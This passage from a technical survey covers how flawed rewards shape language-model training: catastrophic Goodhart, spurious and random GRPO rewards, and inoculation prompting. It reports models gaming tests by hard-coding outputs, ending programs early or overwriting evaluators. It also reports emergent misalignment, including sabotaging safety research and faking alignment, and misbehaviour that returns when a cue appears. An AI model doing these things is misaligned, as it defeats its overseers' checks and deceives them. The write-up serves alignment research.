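The KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the training reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. The distribution of $U$ is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{at}\Pr(U>t)$ tends to infinity for every $a>0$.

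Their first theorem concerns any heavy-tailed distribution $Q$ with a finite mean. For any $M$ and any $\epsilon>0$, there is a distribution $P$ whose mean is above $M$ and whose KL divergence from $Q$ is below $\epsilon$. A policy can therefore achieve arbitrarily high average training reward with almost no KL penalty.

Suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$. If we raise the chance of exceeding 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, and keep relative probabilities unchanged on each side of that threshold, the average reward rises by about 15 and the KL divergence is 0.02. If we instead raise the chance of exceeding a million to one in 100,000, the average rises just as much for a divergence of 0.0003. With a light tail, where the chance of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$, raising either chance to the same level would give a divergence of about 10.

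The second theorem shows that for any light-tailed $Q$, if the KL divergence is bounded, the mean of $P$ is bounded too, and it approaches the mean of $Q$ as the divergence approaches zero. The third theorem extends the first to policies, in any environment with deterministic transitions where the return depends only on the final state. Text generation is such an environment, because each token is added to the text and the reward model scores the finished reply. If the returns of the base policy are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, for any $M$ and ε there is a policy with a mean return above $M$ and an expected KL divergence below ε.

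Together, these theorems describe what Kwa and colleagues call *catastrophic Goodhart*. If the true reward is light-tailed but errors make the training reward heavy-tailed, a policy's training reward can go to infinity as its KL divergence goes to zero, while its true reward approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. The theorems show that such policies exist, but they don't show that training will find them.

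A chi-squared penalty would block the change in the example, because that change has a χ² divergence of about a million. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average reward can rise by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the reward's standard deviation under the base policy. If that standard deviation is finite, a small χ² divergence allows only a small gain.

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy's true reward goes to infinity as the penalty weight $\lambda$ goes to zero, provided that $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, $V$ has no upper limit and $U$ has a continuous distribution. This happens because the multiplier $e^{(V+X)/\lambda}$ splits into one factor for the true reward and another for the error, so the policy gives more weight to replies with a high true reward, whatever their errors.

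Kwa and colleagues found a similar contrast for a method that keeps only outputs with a training reward of at least $t$, which is close to a quantilizer. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent, $V$ has a finite mean, and the tail of $X$ is *subexponential* (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) and sufficiently heavier than that of $V$. As $t$ rises, the average true reward of the selected outputs approaches the average over all outputs, because a very high training reward almost always comes from a very large error. If instead the tail of $X$ is light enough that $\Pr(X>t+1)/\Pr(X>t)$ tends to zero, and $V$ has no upper limit, the average true reward goes to infinity.

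Whether the error is independent of $V$ matters as much as how heavy its tails are. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, $V$ has a standard normal distribution, and the training reward is exactly right except when $V$ is between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero for every value of $V$, yet the highest scores nearly all come from mediocre outputs with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say the average true reward approaches 0 as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because outputs with $V$ near 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold, but that is still finite.

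They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 texts from a chat model scores that were close to normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with very high scores. Using the highest-scoring of these 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. This suggests that the errors of these models are light-tailed, although a stronger search might find worse errors.

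Other researchers have nevertheless seen true performance fall when training optimises too strongly against a reward model. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because the reward model's errors depend on the true reward. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why preference training works. A bounded reward would rule out the catastrophic case, but it can introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

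### When an accurate reward model permits a bad policy

A reward model can be accurate on nearly all its training data and still lead to a bad policy. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask which data distributions rule this out. They scale regret so that 0 is the best policy and 1 is the worst. A data distribution $D$ is *safe*, for an error tolerance ε and a regret limit $L$, if every reward model $\hat r$ with

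$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)|}{\max r-\min r}\right] \le \epsilon$$

leads to a policy with a regret below $L$, where the policy must be optimal for $\hat r$, with or without a penalty. Otherwise $D$ is *unsafe*. A single bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it.

Any distribution that gives every state-action pair some probability is safe if ε is small enough. This holds for every positive regret limit when there is no penalty. With a penalty that is lowest at a reference policy, a small enough ε guarantees less regret than the reference policy, unless that policy is already optimal for the penalised true reward.

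The required accuracy is usually out of reach. Without a penalty, it is sufficient that

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\max J-\min J}{\max r-\min r}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L$$

where $J$ is the true return, and the bound is tight up to a factor of √2. If the rarest pair makes up one in a million records and $L$ is 0.1, ε must be below about 0.00000007, even in the most favourable environment.

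For a fixed ε, many data distributions are unsafe. Fluri and colleagues prove that a distribution $D$ is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least $L$ and the pairs it visits make up less than ε of the data. The reward model can give these pairs an enormous reward and still have a small average error if it is exactly right everywhere else. Their example is a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. People can write a harmful answer in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, and the data will contain almost no examples of some of these styles. If the reward model overrates one of these rare styles, the chatbot may learn to answer dangerous requests in that style.

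No dataset is safe if there are at least 1/ε policies with a regret of at least $L$ and no two of them visit any of the same pairs. With ε at 0.01, a hundred harmful styles would be enough. Their shares of the data cannot add up to more than 1, so at least one style makes up no more than 1% of the data.

Penalising departures from the reference policy does not remove the problem. For any penalty weight, any $L$ between 0 and 1, and any continuous, non-negative penalty, $D$ is unsafe if the pairs visited by some deterministic worst policy make up at most $\epsilon/(1+C)$ of the data. Here $C$ is a finite constant that depends on the environment, the policy, the penalty and $L$. The reward model only has to overrate the bad behaviour by enough to outweigh the penalty. In the earlier calculation, an error of about 1.4 on a one-in-a-million reply was enough to make that reply half of the policy's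 output, but it adds only about 0.0000014 to the average error under the reference policy.

These are worst-case results, and Fluri and colleagues expect reward models to usually generalise better. They treat the training procedure as a black box, so their theorems give no estimate of how often a model makes such an error.

A pessimistic learner does not need bad examples, but a reward model needs examples of every kind of bad behaviour so that it learns to give them low scores. A designer who removes harmful replies from the data a model imitates may therefore still need them in the reward model's training data.

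## Why random rewards can improve language models

Researchers training language models on checked answers have replaced the checking program's verdict with a coin toss to test how much the verdict matters. Some models still became much better at maths. This result resembles the hopper that learned to hop from reversed rewards, but pessimism cannot explain it, because the algorithm that trains these models includes no pessimism.

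### Group-relative updates and the coin toss

The algorithm in most of these experiments is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, often 16.
2. The checker gives each response a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward, $m$, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $s$:

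$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

4. It raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in responses with a negative one.

If 12 of 16 responses are correct, accurate rewards give each correct response an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Suppose a coin toss sets each reward instead, and eight of the tosses land heads. The advantages are then +1 for heads and −1 for tails. On average, six of the correct responses get +1 and six get −1, so their advantages cancel out. The advantages of the wrong responses also cancel out on average.

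*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) points out that if most of the randomly rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalised ones are too. Random rewards therefore don't help simply because they mostly reward correct responses.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove the general result. Let $R$ be the reward for a response, $C$ its correctness, $X$ the prompt and $H$ the history of training so far. If $R$ is an independent coin toss, then

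$$I(R;C\,|\,H,X)=0$$

where $I$ is the *mutual information*, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. To see why, swap the checker for one that marks every wrong answer as right. The coins fall as before, so the model gets the same updates and ends up the same. If its score improves, the reward cannot have shown it which answers were correct.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty checkers, describes a measure of how much signal a noisy reward retains. The measure equals 1 minus the share of wrong answers the checker accepts minus the share of correct answers it rejects. A checker that is always right scores 1, one that is always wrong scores −1, and one that judges at random scores 0. In theory, the model learns if the measure is positive, gets worse if it is negative, and drifts without learning if it is 0. A weak signal can be enough. In one study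 the survey cites, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems, compared with 75.9% when trained with clean rewards.

### Large gains for one family of models

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in maths, for 300 steps with each of five rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

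| The model gets a reward for | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer it gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Heads in a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For the third reward, the researchers kept only the training problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer rather than every wrong answer. They suggest that many of these answers were close to correct, so the training still encouraged mostly sound reasoning.

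Llama and OLMo models gained little from these spurious rewards or got worse. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with the other four rewards, but even they did not improve reliably with the coin toss.

Part of the gain came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B writing Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Its answers were correct in 60.9% of the responses with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, accounting for nearly half of the observed gain.

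The untrained model could also do much better than 49.4% with a different prompt. When Shao and colleagues made it begin each response with a sentence about using Python, it scored 64.4%. When they put a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text before each problem, it scored 68.8%, two points less than after training with coin-toss rewards. Not every such text helped. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the standard chat formatting lowers the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain comes from adapting to this format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt. Shao and colleagues write in the abstract of their revised paper that large gains from random rewards can occur without any genuine improvement in capability.

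This still leaves the question of why coin tosses should move the model towards its better habits.

### Clipping

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to a safeguard in GRPO. The algorithm uses each batch of responses for several updates, eight in their experiments, so the model moves away from the version that wrote them. *Clipping* limits this movement. Let ρ be a token's present probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. For each token, the algorithm maximises

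$$\min\left(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

where the clip function keeps ρ between the two limits, and ε is usually 0.2. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, but a negative advantage still pushes it down. Below the lower limit, the reverse is true.

With coin tosses, the upward and downward pushes cancel between the limits. Outside them, only one kind remains. The average push on a token is therefore proportional to

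$$\begin{cases} +\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\epsilon\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon\le\rho\le 1+\epsilon\\ -\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\epsilon\end{cases}$$

where $\nabla\rho$ is the direction of change in the model that raises the token's probability.

Clipping treats common and rare tokens differently. If a token starts with a probability of 0.02, its upper limit is 0.024, and above that the average update lowers its probability. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so any average update raises its probability. Clipping therefore tends to strengthen what the model already does most, which helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B if its most common habits are also its more accurate ones.

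To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. Without clipping, random rewards produced no meaningful gain on average, though results varied widely and some runs reached high accuracy. Two of the three methods also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which could have reduced the gain by itself.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model with similar settings and found the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is typically at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. The correction could still matter, because the larger part averages to zero over many random rewards, while the correction may keep pushing in one direction and add up over hundreds of steps.

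Chen and colleagues' runs are better evidence against the clipping explanation than the calculation is. The model's responses became less varied with clipping and more varied without it, but accuracy could rise in either case. The conflict with the earlier runs may be due to chance or to their use of a different prompt, since the model is unusually sensitive to prompts.

### Test problems in the pretraining data

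Wu and colleagues think the model was mostly recalling answers. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%, often without having seen the question itself. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. These results are strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data included the older problems, which is known as *contamination*.

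They then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps of calculation and trained the model on those. When the reward was for getting close to the right number, the model's performance improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. When coin tosses decided the reward, training was unstable and didn't reliably improve performance. With reversed rewards, performance quickly collapsed.

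Shao and colleagues' results on competition problems suggest the same conclusion. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), rewards assigned by coin toss raised accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the models, the gains from spurious rewards mostly disappeared.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for recall inside the model. They studied versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with rewards for wrong answers and measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability. On MATH-500, perplexity fell for the correct answers but rose for the problems and answers taken together. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose. They traced the recall to a few middle layers and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling the activity of particular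 neurons there. The perplexity results come from rewarding wrong answers, so they are only indirect evidence about random rewards.

Contamination and clipping could work together. Wu and colleagues argue that a memorised answer consists of high-probability tokens, which clipping favours. In their 10-step arithmetic problems, typical tokens had a probability of about 0.5 and seldom moved outside the clipping limits, so clipping had little effect.

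Chen and colleagues object that rewards set by coin toss also helped a Llama model trained on a stronger model's responses. In a run without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps before training broke down. But they acknowledge that both its base model and the stronger model show contamination on this benchmark, so it may have been recalling answers. Mao and colleagues provide better evidence, having found gains on newly generated word problems. Contamination probably explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but it cannot explain every gain from random rewards.

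### Stronger models and false rewards

Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models suffer less from false rewards. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ responses are correct. They define the *damage* as the total reward above the group average that accurate checking would give the correct responses, minus the total that the coin tosses give them. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}] = \frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

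In a group of 16 responses, this expected value is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. The variance is a quarter of the expected value, so training should be steadier for a model that is usually right. Chen and colleagues did observe smoother training at higher accuracy. They also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved little when trained on harder problems, while two stronger models benefited from them early in training.

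However, the formula supports only part of the explanation. It also gives 1.75 when only 2 of the 16 responses are correct, so greater strength reduces the damage only for a model that is already right more than half the time. The coin tosses also give the correct responses a total of zero on average, so the expected damage is everything that accurate rewards would have taught. That is little for a model that is nearly always right, but a small loss does not explain why random rewards should raise its accuracy.

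### Different learners with the same responses

Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of the responses is what matters. They used two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B. One comes from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens of mostly web text. The other has had 5 billion more tokens from *mid-training*, a stage that uses selected and more task-focused data. Each version wrote a set of responses to arithmetic word problems, and the researchers assigned the rewards by coin toss. They then trained both versions on each set, with identical responses and identical rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates:

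| Responses from | Learner | Starting accuracy (%) | Best final accuracy (%) | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5 | 80.0 | 4.5 |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 57.0 | 13.7 |

With either set, the mid-training version gained more. Both learners had the same number of wrong responses that happened to get a reward, so that number cannot explain the difference. Something about the learner must also matter, and the two differ only in that one of them was trained on about 0.1% more data, of a different kind.

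The best runs give a misleading picture of the typical effect. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points while the mean gain was 4.5, so the other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. A designer could not simply keep the best run, because identifying it requires the correct answers, and the coin toss was supposed to remove the need for them.

Results varied just as much when the models wrote new responses during training. The same mid-training version gained 26.8 points on average, but mainly because four of its eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training versions, the mean change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10. Correct rewards were far more effective, with the version from the end of pretraining gaining 79.5 points, compared with 4.3 from coin-toss rewards.

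The prompt also affected the results. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. In the best run, a later mid-training version improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems, even though the experiment gave it no maths problems and no rewards related to them. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs.

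Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can reveal a *dormant capability*, something the model can nearly do but does not yet do reliably. They acknowledge that the change may be superficial. For example, the model may only become more reliable at producing answers it could already work out. The random-token experiment fits this explanation, since the instruction specified how to lay out a solution.

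Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, also found that the choice of prompts matters when they compared random-reward training on 100 maths prompts with training on 10,000 varied ones. Training on the maths prompts can make the model better at maths if it already gives the correct answers a high probability, whereas training on the varied prompts makes its output more random and its abilities worse. The sets differ in size as well as variety, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

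### How this differs from the survival instinct

Pessimistic offline learners and these language models both do well under an uninformative reward because of earlier data. The hopper learned from recorded episodes, and the language model's habits going into reinforcement learning were shaped mainly by the texts from pretraining and mid-training.

The mechanisms differ when every response gets a reward of zero. A pessimistic learner can still do well, because its penalty for leaving the data makes it prefer some actions over others. GRPO does not change the model, because all the advantages are zero. Random rewards change the model under GRPO only because they favour some responses by chance, or because clipping turns their noise into a bias in the updates.

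The language model's training has no mechanism like pessimism to keep it within the support of a dataset. Shao and colleagues set the weight of the KL penalty to zero, so nothing penalized the model for moving away from its starting policy. Unlike the hopper, which learns from a fixed dataset, the language model also generates its own training data, so if chance strengthens a bad habit, the next batch contains more examples of it.

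Sampling imposes a looser limit, because training cannot directly reinforce a response that the model never writes. Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. A model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing it made no progress for 40 steps and then learned to produce it, but another that started with about a 0.5% chance never did. This limit keeps the model from discovering new behaviour, good or bad, but does not penalise bad behaviour it already shows.

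The models also lack the hopper's protection against a reversed reward. Pessimistic agents often hopped well when trained with a reversed reward, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed on the new arithmetic problems. Li and colleagues proved that positive data bias leads to low regret with high probability for pessimistic learners. No comparable theorem covers coin-toss rewards in GRPO, and their average effect was negative for some versions of OLMo-2.

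### Skills and values

These experiments mainly tested models on maths, with some tests on programming and looking up invented facts. None tested whether random rewards make a model more honest or less willing to cause harm.

The proof by Mao and colleagues applies to honesty as much as to correctness, because a coin toss is independent of every property of a response. Any change in honesty would have to come from the model's existing habits, the prompts, the algorithm or chance. If training strengthens common habits, a model that usually flatters its users could come to flatter them more. In maths, one version of OLMo wrote code in 98% of its responses but was right in only 21% of those, compared with 40% of the rest, so strengthening its habit of writing code would make it less accurate.

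A maths score can rise because a model uses an existing skill more reliably. A model that can write both honest and flattering replies already has both skills. Its values show in which kind it chooses to write, and a random reward favours neither.

Random rewards are also a mild test of whether earlier training can protect a model's values, because they do not systematically favour bad behaviour. A reward with a consistent error can be much more damaging. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was accurate. A proper test would first train the model on data chosen to shape its values, then use a reward that consistently favours behaviour contrary to those values.

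## Changing what language models train on instead of the reward

Many rewards in real use favour bad behaviour. For example, a program that checks code by running a few tests encourages reward hacking, because it gives full marks to code that passes those tests even if the code fails on every other input. Designers who cannot fix such a reward can still change the training examples, the prompts that go with them, or the documents that the model learns from beforehand.

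### Four ways to remove a lesson

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, compare several of these methods in one framework. They start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight λ. If the reward is a sum of separate features $r_i$, each feature contributes its own factor:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\prod_i e^{r_i(x,y)/\lambda}$$

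Nobody may have meant to reward one of these features. Suppose a model flatters the user in 10% of its replies, and the reward gives flattering replies an extra 0.3 points but is otherwise fair. With λ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^3$, or about 20, so the model then flatters the user in 69% of its replies.

Bhalla and colleagues tested four ways to cancel an unwanted factor. Their main dataset was Dolci, an open collection of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. Training on these pairs made models use more bold text, emojis and tables. It also made them comply with harmful requests more often. The table shows how well each method prevented these two changes.

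| Method | What the designer changes | Heavy formatting | Lost refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes examples, or single tokens, that show the feature | Among the best when it removed tokens | Could only block the loss |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds a request for the feature to the training prompts | Less consistent | No consistent gain, so dropped |
| Activation steering | Pushes the model's internal activity towards the feature during training | Less consistent | Needed a redesign to work |
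| Reward shaping | Subtracts a score for the feature from the reward | Among the best | Most consistent |

Unlike potential-based shaping, this kind of reward shaping is meant to change which replies rank highest. In the example, subtracting 0.3 points for flattery brings the rate of flattery back to 10%, and subtracting 0.6 lowers it to about 0.6%. Even perfect filtering could only bring it back to 10%, because filtering removes the incentive to flatter without adding a penalty for it. Reward shaping could therefore not only preserve refusals of harmful requests but strengthen them. It did so fairly consistently in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, without making them refuse more harmless requests.

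The most reliable method in this comparison thus changes the reward. But to use it, the designer only needs to detect one bad feature, not write down the whole true reward.

The formula assumes that the features are separate, but often they are not. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the other kinds usually became rarer too. Narrow habits were harder to remove. The researchers tried to suppress four, including flattery in answers about physics, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for inventing web links on sensitive topics. For another of the four, writing questionable fan fiction, they filtered out the examples, but the model still became somewhat more inclined to write it, probably because an earlier training stage had included many more.

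All four methods require the designer to know what to remove. To find candidates, Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler features. They compared the features of preferred and rejected replies to predict which features would become more common across the dataset, and these predictions closely matched what happened in training ($R^2 = 0.9$). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$), partly because each kind often makes up only about 0.1% of the data.

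### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting is the least intuitive of the four methods. Two groups, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), developed it at about the same time, in papers that are both called *Inoculation Prompting*. It has four steps:

1. Collect prompts and replies that show a useful skill together with some unwanted behaviour.
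2. Add an instruction to each prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour.
3. Train the model to imitate the unchanged replies to the changed prompts.
4. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

In the simplest demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. The model then answered unrelated questions the same way. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English, still often in capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the instruction was included in the prompts for the Spanish half, the trained model reliably answered in French.

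Wichers and colleagues applied the method to reward hacking. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one test shown in the prompt. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before. They think it learned valid Python and how to follow instructions from the cheating examples. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use C#, worked much worse.

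The training data keeps the bad action, but only in states where someone has asked for it. This leaves ordinary prompts out of the data, so the method relies on how the model generalises to them.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the bad behaviour less surprising. Suppose the model from the earlier example is trained to imitate a dataset in which 69% of the replies are flattering. With ordinary prompts it flatters 10% of the time, so training has to change it a great deal. If a request for flattery already raises its rate to 69%, training doesn't need to make it flatter more often. To test this idea, Tan and colleagues first trained a model to answer in Spanish after the sentence "You are Bob". That sentence then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar link between "Alice" and capital letters worked less well.

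This explanation suggests choosing the instruction by trying several on the untrained model and picking the one that produces the most bad behaviour. In four of five cases, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly an instruction produced the behaviour and how well it protected against that behaviour. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained Qwen-2-7B cheat, yet they still reduced cheating after training, so the explanation is incomplete.

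Small changes in wording can also have a large effect. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user's maths was always right. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected the model against agreeing with wrong answers later, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. They also warn that longer training may weaken the protection. Inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when asked to.

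### Reward hacking that spreads

Training on one kind of bad behaviour can lead to others. A model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Tan and colleagues produced it even with harmless data, by training a model to express odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the effect in models trained on insecure code, reward hacking or odd tastes, though the models still learned the behaviour they were trained on.

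MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* that reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that the models in that study learned to cheat on coding tasks, then sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. Inoculation prompting was the most reliable of the remedies MacDiarmid and colleagues tried.

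Jose and Stastny reproduced this result with Llama-3.3-70B and 103 coding problems whose tests they had made incorrect. The model could pass by hard-coding the expected outputs or by ending the program before the tests ran. Their misalignment score combined ten measures, including whether the model would blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, except those whose training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, which scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

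The model exploited the same flawed reward with and without the inoculation prompt, but the prompt changed what else it learned from cheating. However, Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether such remedies remove the bad behaviour or only limit it to certain prompts. They asked trained models general questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without cues that resembled the training prompts. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

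| Training | Model | No cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0 | 0.4 |
| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0 | 7.1 |
| Hitler persona with inoculation | GPT-4.1 | 6 | 13 |

In the first two rows, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text. Mixing in good data hid the problem from an ordinary test, but training on good data afterwards removed nearly all of it. In the third row, the cue was a note that the question was for a class.

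In the last row, the training data was 90 questions with answers that fit Hitler's biography. A model trained on them without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of the training data. Inoculation largely or completely prevented this in nine of ten runs. But when Dubiński and colleagues put the inoculation prompt back, the inoculated model called itself Hitler almost every time. Instructions that resembled the prompt but meant the opposite sometimes had the same effect.

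Inoculation works by linking the behaviour to a request, so some return of the behaviour is expected. The danger is that the model may treat a much wider range of prompts as requests than the designer intended. For example, after inoculation against the effects of insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when instructed to be "maximally truth-seeking".

Training a model on its own responses instead of another model's can reduce misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for false answers. With the same prompt at test time, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself and 21.6% if another model had. After training on its own answers, it gave no misaligned answers with harmless or opposite versions of the prompt. Qwen3-32B did not benefit in the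 same way.

### Changing the prompt after the response

Inoculation has a side effect in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training data. A prompt that permits cheating can make it cheat sooner. *Recontextualisation* avoids this by using one prompt to produce the responses and another to train on them. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, describe three steps:

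1. The model responds to prompts that discourage misbehaviour.
2. The designer attaches these responses to more permissive prompts.
3. Training rewards the model as if it had written the responses to the permissive prompts.

The discouraging prompt should make cheating rarer, so the faulty reward reinforces less of it. Any remaining cheating looks like a response to permission, while the honest responses teach the model to behave well even when cheating is permitted. Azarbal and colleagues report that, with the rewards unchanged, the method reduced sycophancy, special-casing of code to pass incorrect tests, overwriting of the functions that evaluate the code, and overfitting to the evaluator's criteria in chat. In an online comment, Azarbal adds that the largest relative improvement came when the test prompt encouraged misbehaviour, which is where ordinary inoculation is weakest.

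Removing a prompt that encourages cheating from the training data can make a model cheat more, even if the designer also removes every solution that cheats. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included an incorrect test. A system prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and the model cheated in 28% of its solutions. They removed all of these, which left 146 honest solutions, and trained the model on the rest without the system prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the model then cheated significantly more than before training. When they kept the system prompt in the training data, it cheated less than before training.

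This is a failure of *outcome filtering*, which selects training examples by their final result. The filter checked only the finished programs, but the model trained on whole responses, including its reasoning. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Training without the system prompt taught the model to reason this way without any encouragement. In the thermostat log, the designer could see the whole action by looking at the heater switch. A language model's action includes its reasoning, so a filter that checks only the answer can leave unwanted behaviour in the support.

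Other models cheated more after training on the same responses than after training with the original prompt, so the effect does not depend entirely on hidden patterns that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up. However, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after this training than before. The experiment did not include training on the programs alone, which would have directly tested whether the reasoning was responsible.

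### Describing the evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tells the model how good the feedback is by labelling each training prompt with a description of the evaluator's faults. After training, the method uses a label that describes a better evaluator than any used in training.

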